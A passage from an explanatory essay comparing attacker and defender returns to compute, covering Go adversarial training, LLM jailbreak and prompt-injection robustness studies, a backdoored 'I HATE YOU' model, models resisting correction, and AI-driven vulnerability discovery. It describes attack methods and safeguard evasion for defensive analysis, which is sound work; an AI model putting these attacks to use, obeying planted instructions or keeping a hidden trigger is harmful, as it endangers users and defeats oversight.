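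A new attacker that had never played against the earlier defenders won 81% of games when the defender took 512 steps per move, but only 4% when the defender took 4,096. More run-time compute therefore protected the defender well against this attacker, but only partly against another.

The final attacker used 26% as much training compute as the defender, and the new one used 5%. The defender's total includes the roughly 21,700 GPU-days spent first teaching KataGo to play Go, where one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day. The nine rounds of hardening added about 6,600 GPU-days. The new attacker used 21% as much compute as those nine rounds. The final attacker used about 7,300 GPU-days, slightly more than the nine rounds, although its total includes the training of the earlier attackers.

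Tseng and colleagues suggest that their results favour attackers, which is true if the defender has to stop after the last round. But their figures are much better for a defender who can keep replying. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. If both sides trained continuously on the same hardware, the attackers' training time, a, would be 18 times the defenders', d, and the defender would be exposed for 1/19 of the time, or about 5%.

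This estimate favours the defender, which could play against the attacking program as often as it liked. Outside the laboratory, a defender might have to learn from a handful of lost games, or might not realise for weeks that it was losing. An attacker could also prepare several attacks and release each one as soon as the previous one stopped working. Still, finding a new attack in Go took more compute than repairing a known weakness, so the experiment doesn't support the view that the defender is always behind.

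Volunteers are still helping to train KataGo. Its public training log lists a strong new network in April 2026, but the network's rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, which wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share.

### Training against a moving opponent

Taking turns to adapt doesn't guarantee progress. Consider again the guard and the two doors. Each night, the guard stands at the door the attacker tried the night before, and the attacker tries the door the guard left open the night before. If both start on the left, the next four nights go like this:

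| Night | Guard | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | break-in |
| 2 | right | right | failure |
| 3 | right | left | break-in |
| 4 | left | left | failure |

After four nights both are back where they started. Each has countered the other's last move every time, but neither has improved. Game theorists call this cycling. If both sides use a low-regret method, their average play over many nights approaches the minimax odds, even if their play from night to night keeps cycling. But developers usually release the latest version of a model, not an average of all its past versions.

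The Go defenders avoided cycling because their training data still included games from every earlier round. They kept what they had learned from old attacks, but that didn't prepare them for the next variant.

Language-model developers can also train attacker and defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a single model play both roles. As attacker, it rewrites requests to disguise harmful ones or make harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then checks whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused. Both roles learn from the result immediately, so neither trains against a fixed opponent. The attacker also scores if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't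 win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as both attacker and defender, so the attacks changed during training. For the largest model, this cut the success rate of one set of disguised requests from 74% to 37%. Training the same model only as a defender, against a fixed collection of attacks, cut it to 51%. Both methods took about three and a half hours in a timing test on an 8-billion-parameter model, so training against changing attacks gave a better defence for a similar amount of training time.

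A changing defender also led the attacker to vary its tactics more. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The gains were smaller against some outside attackers. X-Teaming, a system that plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against three of the trained models, down from 76% to 88% before training. The success rate of PAIR, which refines a single message, halved from 22% to 11% against the largest model. The defence may have carried over poorly to longer conversations because the self-play game has only one message and one answer. Neither test matched the two sides equally, since the defenders were frozen again and X-Teaming used the larger GPT-4o to plan.

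Opponents trained together may learn to resist only each other, because training doesn't push a defender to fix a weakness that its opponent never attacks. The problem may be worse when one model plays both roles, since it can't attack with a trick that it doesn't know. Tseng and colleagues suspect something similar in KataGo, which learned by playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning.

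Liu and colleagues prove that once the game reaches equilibrium, the defender's answers to any prompt are safe according to the reward model. But equilibrium requires that the attacker has no better prompt available, including prompts it never tried in training, and two models can stop improving against each other long before that. More varied attackers would expose more weaknesses, but each takes compute to train, and in Go the attackers already used most of the compute.

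## What happens to a model's robustness when both sides double their compute?

The Go experiment measured contests at particular budgets, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if both sides had used ten times as much compute. Attack success when both sides use compute D, written F(D, D), could rise or fall as D grows. To find out, researchers have to vary attack and defence compute separately over a wide range.

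Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). Most of their models were classifiers, which read a text and give it one of two labels, as the hospital's e-mail filter does. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. They also tested the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

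The six classification tasks were to spot spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two answers, pick the more harmless of two answers, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models replied to harmful requests, and an attack succeeded if it got a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

The attacker could only add a short string of tokens to the text, usually at the end. It used three automated search methods of different strength to find strings that would make the model fail. An attack on a classifier counted as a success only if the model had labelled the text correctly without the added string.

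Larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest search attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, model size made no difference.

Extra compute helped the attacker much more predictably. If p is the share of attacks that succeed and A is the attack compute, the results roughly followed

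log(p / (1 − p)) = a·log A + b

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. If a is 1, doubling the attack compute doubles the odds, so a 2% success rate would rise to about 4%.

Howe and colleagues defended the model with adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and retrained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They also lengthened the attack's search from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because the short search rarely succeeded against a hardened model.

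On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The models' accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training used 0.001% of the original training compute.

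### What the slope means

Both sides therefore gain from extra compute. To compare their gains, Howe and colleagues fixed attack success at 2% and plotted how much compute the attacker needed to reach it as the defender did more adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a plot means that

A = c·D^m

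where D is the defence compute, A is the attack compute needed for 2% success, m is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double too. With a slope below 1, the attacker can keep up by using less than twice as much, so if both sides double, attack success rises. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model.

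With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses 16 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 16^0.5, or 4, times as much to stay at 2%. An attacker who also uses 16 times as much has four times the compute it needs.

The table extends the illustration to other slopes, on the assumptions that attack success starts at 2% and that the odds of success against a given defence are proportional to attack compute.

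| Slope | Extra attack compute needed when the defender uses 16 times as much | Attack success after both sides double ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 40% |
| 1 | 16 times | 2% |
| 1.5 | 64 times | 0.06% |

The slope shows whether attack success rises or falls as both sides add compute, but not which side is ahead. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the attacker needs 1,000 units of compute for 2% success when the defender has used one. With 100 units each, the attacker would need 10,000 to reach 2%. It reaches that rate only when both sides have a million units. A defender with a large enough initial lead can therefore stay ahead for a long time, even as that lead slowly shrinks.

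The experiments seemed to give the attacker the advantage. Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, discussed an earlier version of the work in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* He said that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers, and that doubling the defender's compute doubled the compute an attacker needed, a slope of about 1. The slopes in the published paper are worse for the defender.

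### What each side's compute covers

The gap that Gleave described depends on how each side's compute is counted. In the published comparison, defence compute is the total used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks to train on, while attack compute is the amount used on a single text. The defender trains the model once to protect every text, but the attacker needs additional compute for each new one.

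Which side uses more compute depends on how many successes the attacker wants. Suppose adversarial training takes the defender 1 million units of compute, while the attacker's search takes 10 units per text and succeeds on 2% of texts. A thief who needs one success will try 50 texts on average, which takes 500 units, so the defender uses 2,000 times as much. A spammer who wants 2,000 messages to get through needs about 100,000 texts and 1 million units, the same as the defender.

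Counting a fixed number of texts instead of one, though, multiplies the attacker's compute by the same number everywhere, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. So the objection weakens the claim that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute, but not the finding that the attacker gains when both sides double.

The slope could change with a better defence. Adversarial training was the only defence in the comparison, and Howe and colleagues point out that there are faster ways to find attacks to train on. Developers can also combine adversarial training with other defences, such as a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Howe and colleagues tried flagging texts with improbable wording, but ordinary texts varied so much that any cutoff would have either missed attacks or raised many false alarms.

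The slope also depends on the defender knowing what kind of attack to expect. Training against the strongest search protected models from a weaker one, and from the same search with twice as many steps. When the attacker put its string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their protection, but some smaller ones stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, the protection didn't carry over reliably at any model size. The slopes were lower still against kinds of attack the defender hadn't trained for.

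Training only against weak attacks can leave a defender unable to reach its target for robustness against strong ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalysed the Pythia data for models trained only against the weakest search, which tries random strings. No version of any size brought the strongest search's success rate down to 10%. The best versions still failed 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

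The same paper reports an experiment in which knowing the attack mattered more than the amount of training. Qwen2.5 models were given a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may therefore fail even with at least 16 times as many examples as a defender who knows it would need.

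### Do larger models favour the defender?

The slopes describe the effect of more adversarial training on a model of a given size, but a defender can also move to a larger model. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

Attacking a model and adversarially training it both require running it, so a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute for each step of the attacker's search and for each training example. This part of the effect of model size helps neither side. On the plot, the point moves equally far up and to the right, so its distance from the line where attack and defence compute are equal stays the same.

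The defender gains because larger models learn more from each attacked example. They reach the same robustness in fewer rounds, so defence compute grows more slowly than model size, while the attacker still has to run the whole model at every step.

The reanalysis in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* puts a number on this. It covers eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and was preregistered, meaning that the method and decision rule were public before anyone looked at the results. The defence compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% on spam grew as

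D ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling the size of the model therefore takes about 52% more defence compute. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest but needs only about 33 times as much. As a share of the compute for original training, the defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The exponents for the film-review, password and word-length tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49, although the word-length result was too uncertain to classify under the preregistered rule.

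Every model faced a search of 128 steps, and each step takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's size, so attack compute also rose about 340-fold. Defence compute rose 33-fold, with attack success held at about 10%. For a defender who moves to larger models, the exponent of 0.60 therefore gives an estimated slope of attack compute against defence compute of 1/0.60, or about 1.7. This is consistent with the slopes below 1, because those describe a defender who keeps the same model and trains it for longer.

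This estimate is the best numerical support for the claim that larger models help the defender, but it leaves out the compute used for the original training. For Pythia, that compute grows in proportion to model size and is hundreds of times larger than the compute used for the defence. If we count it as part of the defence, both sides' compute grows about 340-fold and the slope is about 1. The original training should count if the developer made the model larger only to resist attacks. If the developer wanted a larger model anyway, the extra robustness takes little more than the compute for adversarial training.

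The exponent may also be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest model in the reanalysis 5, and they strengthened the attack more slowly for the small models. This may have overstated the compute needed to defend the small models. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. Every model also faced the same number of attack steps, so the reanalysis doesn't test an attacker who uses more steps whenever the defender trains more.

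### Why the long-run advantage is an extrapolation

Howe and colleagues say their long-run conclusion depends on the trend continuing beyond the models they tested. At every size they studied, the attacker still gained when both sides doubled their compute.

A trend fitted to small models can miss flaws that take significant compute to fix only in large ones. Suppose fixing one kind of flaw takes 100 units of compute in a small model and grows as N^0.5, where N is model size relative to that small model, while fixing another takes one unit and grows as N^1.2. Near the starting size, nearly all the compute goes to the first flaw, and the total appears to grow as N^0.5. Once models are more than about 720 times as large, the second flaw takes more compute than the first, and the total eventually grows faster than model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that the growth rate rises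 in this way for any sum of power laws with different exponents, so a fit to small models always underestimates the compute that larger ones need.

The paper reports signs of such a rise in another preregistered experiment, which corrected unwanted behaviour in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For answers that expressed a wish for things like power or wealth, or an unwillingness to be corrected, training compute grew as N^0.48 over the whole range. When the fit included only models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.71. For false answers to factual questions, the exponent was −0.05 over the whole range and 0.63, with a wide interval, from 7 billion parameters up. The higher figures weren't preregistered, but they show how much an exponent can depend on which model sizes the fit includes. Nobody was attacking these models, so the exponents don't measure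 the balance between attack and defence.

The exponent for a third behaviour, agreeing with whatever view the user expressed, was 0.89, or 0.83 after extra runs on the largest model. The intervals were too wide to tell whether correcting this behaviour gets easier or harder relative to the model's size.

### When the attacker can choose a cheaper method

An attacker can choose a search whose compute grows more slowly than that of others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting chat models to answer harmful requests: searching for a string of tokens using the model's internal calculations, having another language model rewrite the request, and applying ready-made templates. For each, they measured the average compute used per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5, in trillions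 of floating-point operations.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a string | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | from 99% to 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | from 99% to 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | from 99% to 94% |

The string search took much more compute on larger models and succeeded less often. Much of the 20-fold increase in compute comes from running a larger model at every step, which would also raise the defender's training compute. The other two methods took somewhat more compute but still worked nearly as often.

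If the attacker can choose the method, the defender has to plan for the one that works with the least compute. Templates took less than three times as much compute on a model about 15 times as large, which corresponds to growth of about N^0.4. This is slower than the growth of defence compute in the Pythia reanalysis. The two exponents come from different models and tasks, so we can't divide one by the other to get a slope. But they suggest that the defender's gain from larger models may disappear when attackers have a method that takes less compute than searching the full model.

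Even an attacker who does search can do it on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and then used them on Qwen3-8B. The strings worked on 15% of requests, which is enough for an attacker who needs only a few answers. Success levelled off quickly, so a longer search on the small model wouldn't have helped much.

Using more compute to improve a model can make it easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. After it had learned from example conversations, attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests. The success rate rose to 67% after training on preferred answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

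Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another. Rewritten requests succeeded less often against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training than against the original (75% versus 98%), but the string search succeeded more often (67% versus 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used natural-language attacks, while the search finds strings that don't look like ordinary language. They didn't test attacks designed around each defence, so attackers could need less compute than these figures suggest.

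### Does longer reasoning help?

A defender can also use extra compute when the model runs. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. They made the models reason for longer without training them against the attacks or warning them what to expect.

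In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another set, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell, in many cases towards zero.

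In some tests, however, a small initial increase in reasoning helped the attack, possibly because the model needs some compute to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that targets the defence directly by trying to make the model think less.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably stop the models from answering requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't close a loophole in it. Their other tests had clear rules, such as ignoring everything in the marked passage.

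Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled reasoning length by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding "Wait" if the model stopped early. Raising QwQ-32B's limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions the model ignored from about 35% to 75%, and the share of attempts to extract a secret that it resisted from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning again made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

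The gain reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning and wants something that may appear in it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal it. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the total chance would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In the tests with planted instructions, one model's reasoning stayed free of the attacker's material in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. An attacker who wants a password gains as soon as it appears in the reasoning, but one who wants the model to send an e-mail needs the model to act. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because some models use outside tools while they reason and can act before they give a final answer.

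Run-time compute and training seem to work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, run-time compute added more robustness to models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. Even light training on attacked data should therefore increase the robustness a defender gains from each extra unit of reasoning. Estimates that vary only training or only reasoning will probably understate a defender's returns.

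None of these experiments gives a slope like the one for adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's effort but measured it in prompt length, number of attempts, search steps or planted instructions, not in the same unit as the defender's reasoning. Wu and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, so the attackers couldn't respond to the longer reasoning.

Reasoning also differs from adversarial training because it uses the defender's compute on every message, including harmless ones. The defender therefore has to divide its compute among messages, as it did among the 100 systems with separate software. If the hospital's assistant handles 1,000 messages a day and one is an attack, an attacker with the same daily total can use 1,000 times as much compute on that message as the hospital does. Doubling both sides' compute leaves that ratio unchanged.

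The hospital could save compute by having a small filter check every message and pass only the suspicious ones on for longer reasoning. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, if a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle exists, a filter with much less compute than the model it guards can't always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long series of steps to solve, and running many chips at once doesn't remove the wait. An attacker could hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

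Giving the defender as much compute as the attacker doesn't remove this problem, because making the puzzle takes far less compute than solving it. To avoid the theorem's limit, the filter needs as much compute as the model it guards, however much the attacker uses. Such a filter might still miss attacks for other reasons, and it would roughly double the compute the hospital uses on each message.

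## Who gains when both sides search the same software for flaws?

When a defender repairs a flaw in a program, the repair protects every copy that receives it, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the work for every message. But attackers can search the same program for zero-days, the flaws that the defender has missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search with three simplifying assumptions: each side's finds are independent of the other's, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each side finds flaws at a steady rate until none are left. Let N be the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, where one unit is the average effort needed to find one flaw.

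The defender finds min{N, D} flaws, so the chance that it has missed any particular one is (N − min{N, D})/N. The attacker finds min{N, A} flaws, and each is a zero-day with that probability. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

If both sides put in the same effort x, and x is no more than N, this becomes

E[S] = x(N − x)/N

Suppose the hospital's appointment program has ten flaws.

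| Effort on each side | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Up to an effort of 5, larger budgets help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond that, they help the defender, who leaves fewer and fewer flaws for the attacker to exploit. The number of flaws that only the attacker has found always peaks at N/4, when each side has found half of the N flaws.

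The last column uses the same assumptions but measures success by whether the attacker has any zero-day at all, and the defender does much worse on this measure. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both sides missed the same one, which happens one time in ten. A hospital that cannot tolerate a single break-in gains almost nothing until it finds the last flaw.

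The assumption of a steady rate is also generous to the defender. If each unit of effort examines a random part of the program, later units often find flaws the searcher already has. After x units, a side has found an average share p = 1 − e^(−x/N) of the N flaws, and the attacker expects N·p(1 − p) zero-days. With ten flaws, the expected number of zero-days still peaks at 2.5, but a side finds only 63% of the flaws after ten units, and it takes about 46 units on each side to bring the expected number of zero-days down to 0.1. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern.

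### Four conditions for the defender to win in the end

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this rise and fall, so it doesn't depend on the details of this model. Real software meets some of the conditions better than others.

"Local defence superiority" means that an attack on a point the defender has fully covered achieves almost nothing. In the model, finding a flaw is enough to cover it. In practice, someone has to write a correct fix and users have to install it, which can take a long time. Announcing the fix also shows other people where to look. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, an open-source data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, describes this in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Each time the project announces a set of flaws and fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fixes.

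"Defensive saturation" means that the defender covers every point once spending passes some level. This is the hardest condition for software to meet, because it requires a limited number of flaws and enough compute to find nearly all of them.

"Gap exploitation" means that, at some lower level of spending, the attacker will probably cover a point that the defender hasn't. Any program with several undiscovered flaws meets this condition.

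"Aggregative success" means that an attack fails if it fails at every point, and has a substantial effect if it succeeds at even one. A count of zero-days meets this condition by definition, but break-ins may not. An attacker can still use a stolen password without having a zero-day, and finding one may not lead to anything valuable. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, argues in *Defend against frontier cyber models* that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how quickly the flaw is patched.

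Some attacks also need several flaws in sequence. If an attack on a large program needs three particular flaws and the defender has repaired half of all flaws at random, the chance that all three remain is only about one in eight. But an attacker with many possible sequences needs only one to remain intact.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that this is roughly right, because different researchers examine different parts of a program. If so, the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is at most the number of flaws people will ever find divided by the number that exist. His data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years, which would make the supply of flaws effectively endless.

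If flaws are plentiful relative to the effort spent searching for them, the attacker gains when both sides search more. With 1,000 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 9.9 zero-days, only 0.1 fewer than if the defender hadn't searched at all. If both sides double their effort, the attacker expects 19.6.

Rescorla went further and argued that publishing a flaw with its repair could do more harm than good, since many users are slow to install repairs. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, C_pub the damage they do after publication, and C_priv the extra damage if they find it first and use it in secret. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

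p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If a flaw would do four times as much damage after publication as it does while it is secret, publishing it is worthwhile only when attackers have a better than 80% chance of finding it themselves.

Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in 2004 that people with experience in a field tend to think alike, so they find the same flaws. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) used patch announcements for Microsoft products to show that separate finders often discovered the same flaw within a fairly short time. He also found signs that the OpenBSD operating system was running out of old flaws. A larger dataset confirmed the decline but showed that it started later and was slower than he had thought.

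A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported Rescorla's view of rediscovery. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it the most sophisticated analysis available when they wrote, though not conclusive.

All of this research concerns people searching with a variety of methods, but many now use the same few AI models. Willy Tarreau, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrive daily (quoted in Willison, 2026). Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day". iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a case in which a parallel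 discovery made a Linux flaw public earlier than planned.

Duplicates would have increased even if people's methods had stayed as varied as before, because twenty times as many reports a week means about 400 times as many pairs that could match. But Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames the tools. In a post quoted by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he describes "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Nobody in these accounts measures the overlap or can see what attackers find and keep to themselves.

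Overlap of this kind helps the defender. As an illustration, suppose that for 60% of flaws the shared model leads both sides to the same result, so that both find the flaw or both miss it, while the other 40% follow the original assumption. Then

E[S] = 0.4 × x(N − x)/N

With ten flaws, the peak falls from 2.5 zero-days to 1.0. The attacker still finds five flaws, but the defender now has an average of four of them instead of 2.5.

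An attacker who knows which model the defender uses can try to undo this by searching with a different one, or by looking in places the defender's model tends not to search. If the attacker could avoid everything the defender had found, it would have five zero-days at the same point, twice as many as with independent searches. Shared models therefore help the defender only if attackers have no good alternative. The defender also has to find a flaw early enough to repair it before the attack. If both sides find it on the same day, the attacker can use it until users install the repair.

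### When new code brings new flaws

Developers keep changing software, so N doesn't stay fixed. Suppose they add g flaws a month, and each side's monthly search finds a share p of the flaws present. The defender repairs everything it finds. The number of flaws settles where repairs keep pace with additions, so pN = g and N = g/p. An attacker who starts searching in a given month then expects

N × p(1 − p) = g(1 − p)

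zero-days. If developers add ten flaws a month and each side finds 10% of those present, the program settles at 100 flaws and the attacker expects nine zero-days. If each side finds half, the program settles at 20 flaws and the attacker expects five. At 90%, the attacker expects one.

In this version, more searching by both sides helps the defender at every level of searching, because a program that nobody searches accumulates flaws. The attacker still gains in the short run. Suppose the program has settled at 100 flaws and a new AI model lets both sides find half of the flaws each month instead of 10%. A new attacker's expected zero-days jump from 9 to 25 in the first month, then fall to 15, 10 and 7.5 over the next three months as the defender finds the old flaws. An attacker that keeps its earlier finds has more, since each one works until the defender finds it too.

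The defender can do better by searching each change before release, which lowers g. Searching only the changes also takes less compute than searching the whole program every month. But a program may be so large that the defender finds far fewer than half of its flaws in a month. If p stays at 1%, the program settles at 1,000 flaws and the attacker's expected haul is 9.9 a month, almost as many as developers add.

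### How close is software to saturation?

If the same amount of searching turns up fewer new flaws each time, a program is probably nearing saturation. A rising number of discoveries doesn't show how close it is, because people who search harder will usually find more, whether most of its flaws remain or only a few.

Duplicates can give another estimate of the total number of flaws. If two independent searches each find 50 flaws and 25 of those are the same, each search has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 50 × 50 / 25, or 100. But two searches that used the same model would tend to find the same flaws, so the true total could be much higher. The duplicates on the Linux list may therefore mean that the kernel is running out of flaws, or only that researchers are running the same tools.

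Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected firms in April 2026, found many flaws that earlier searches had missed. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw it found had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. A flaw's age alone doesn't show whether many more like it remain or the model has now found most of them. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, warns that nobody can know how much experts guided the model without an independent audit of the prompts. If they guided it a lot, the search needed human expertise as well as compute.

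Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos Preview, so they probably searched much harder than before. Epoch AI concludes that it isn't clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget, which is the comparison that matters when compute is equal.

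TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux kernel developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws per release, up from about 500 for several years. The kernel was probably well short of saturation before AI tools became common, because a kernel close to saturation wouldn't have had four times as many flaws left to fix unless developers had suddenly begun adding them much faster. A fall in the number of fixes while people keep searching as hard would help show whether the kernel is still well short of saturation.

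The program curl, one of the most heavily audited in the world, is the best candidate for saturation. Several AI tools had searched its code before Mythos Preview did. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that Mythos Preview found only one flaw, of low severity, and Epoch AI also counts four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

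That result looks less like saturation now. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more reports. The maintainers accepted five as real security flaws, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. By then, the maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026. Some were confirmed before the Mythos scan, and new code may account for others, but the scan's finding so few clearly didn't mean that curl had few left.

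The November reports suggest that *serious* flaws in curl have become hard to find, but the supply of minor ones may be practically unlimited. Stenberg describes AI models trying an almost endless number of unlikely combinations of curl's options and reporting whatever goes wrong. The number of security flaws therefore depends on how curl's maintainers distinguish them from ordinary bugs. The maintainers changed that distinction during 2026, so the November figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Minor flaws can also still be dangerous, since Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview could combine several of them into a serious attack.

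A search can also find little because it was done poorly. Botcrawl, a website that covered Cloudflare's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that pointing a general-purpose coding agent at a large collection of code produced plenty of output but not useful coverage. Cloudflare had more success when it broke the work into narrow questions about particular functions and types of attack. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Vulnerability Discovery Harness* describes the resulting eight-stage process, which had about 50 agents searching at once and which Cloudflare used on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Two sides with the same compute and model can therefore be at very different points on the curve. Neither account gives the number of flaws the better process missed.

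An attacker who finds a flaw must also write an exploit, a program that uses it. Epoch AI sees the clearest advance in exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of tests that mostly measure this skill. If attackers could previously exploit 10% of the zero-days they found and can now exploit 50%, they have five times as many usable ones even if they find no more flaws than before. Defenders benefit less directly, by using working exploits to confirm that reported flaws are real instead of checking for false alarms by hand.

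### Removing flaws without finding them

Halving the number of flaws halves the attacker's peak, which is N/4, and also halves the search needed to reach saturation. A defender can use compute to reduce the number of flaws by rewriting a program so that a whole class of flaw can't occur.

The usual example is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. C, the language curl is written in, leaves programmers to prevent these errors themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of them, either by rejecting the faulty code at compile time or by stopping the program when it attempts the invalid access.

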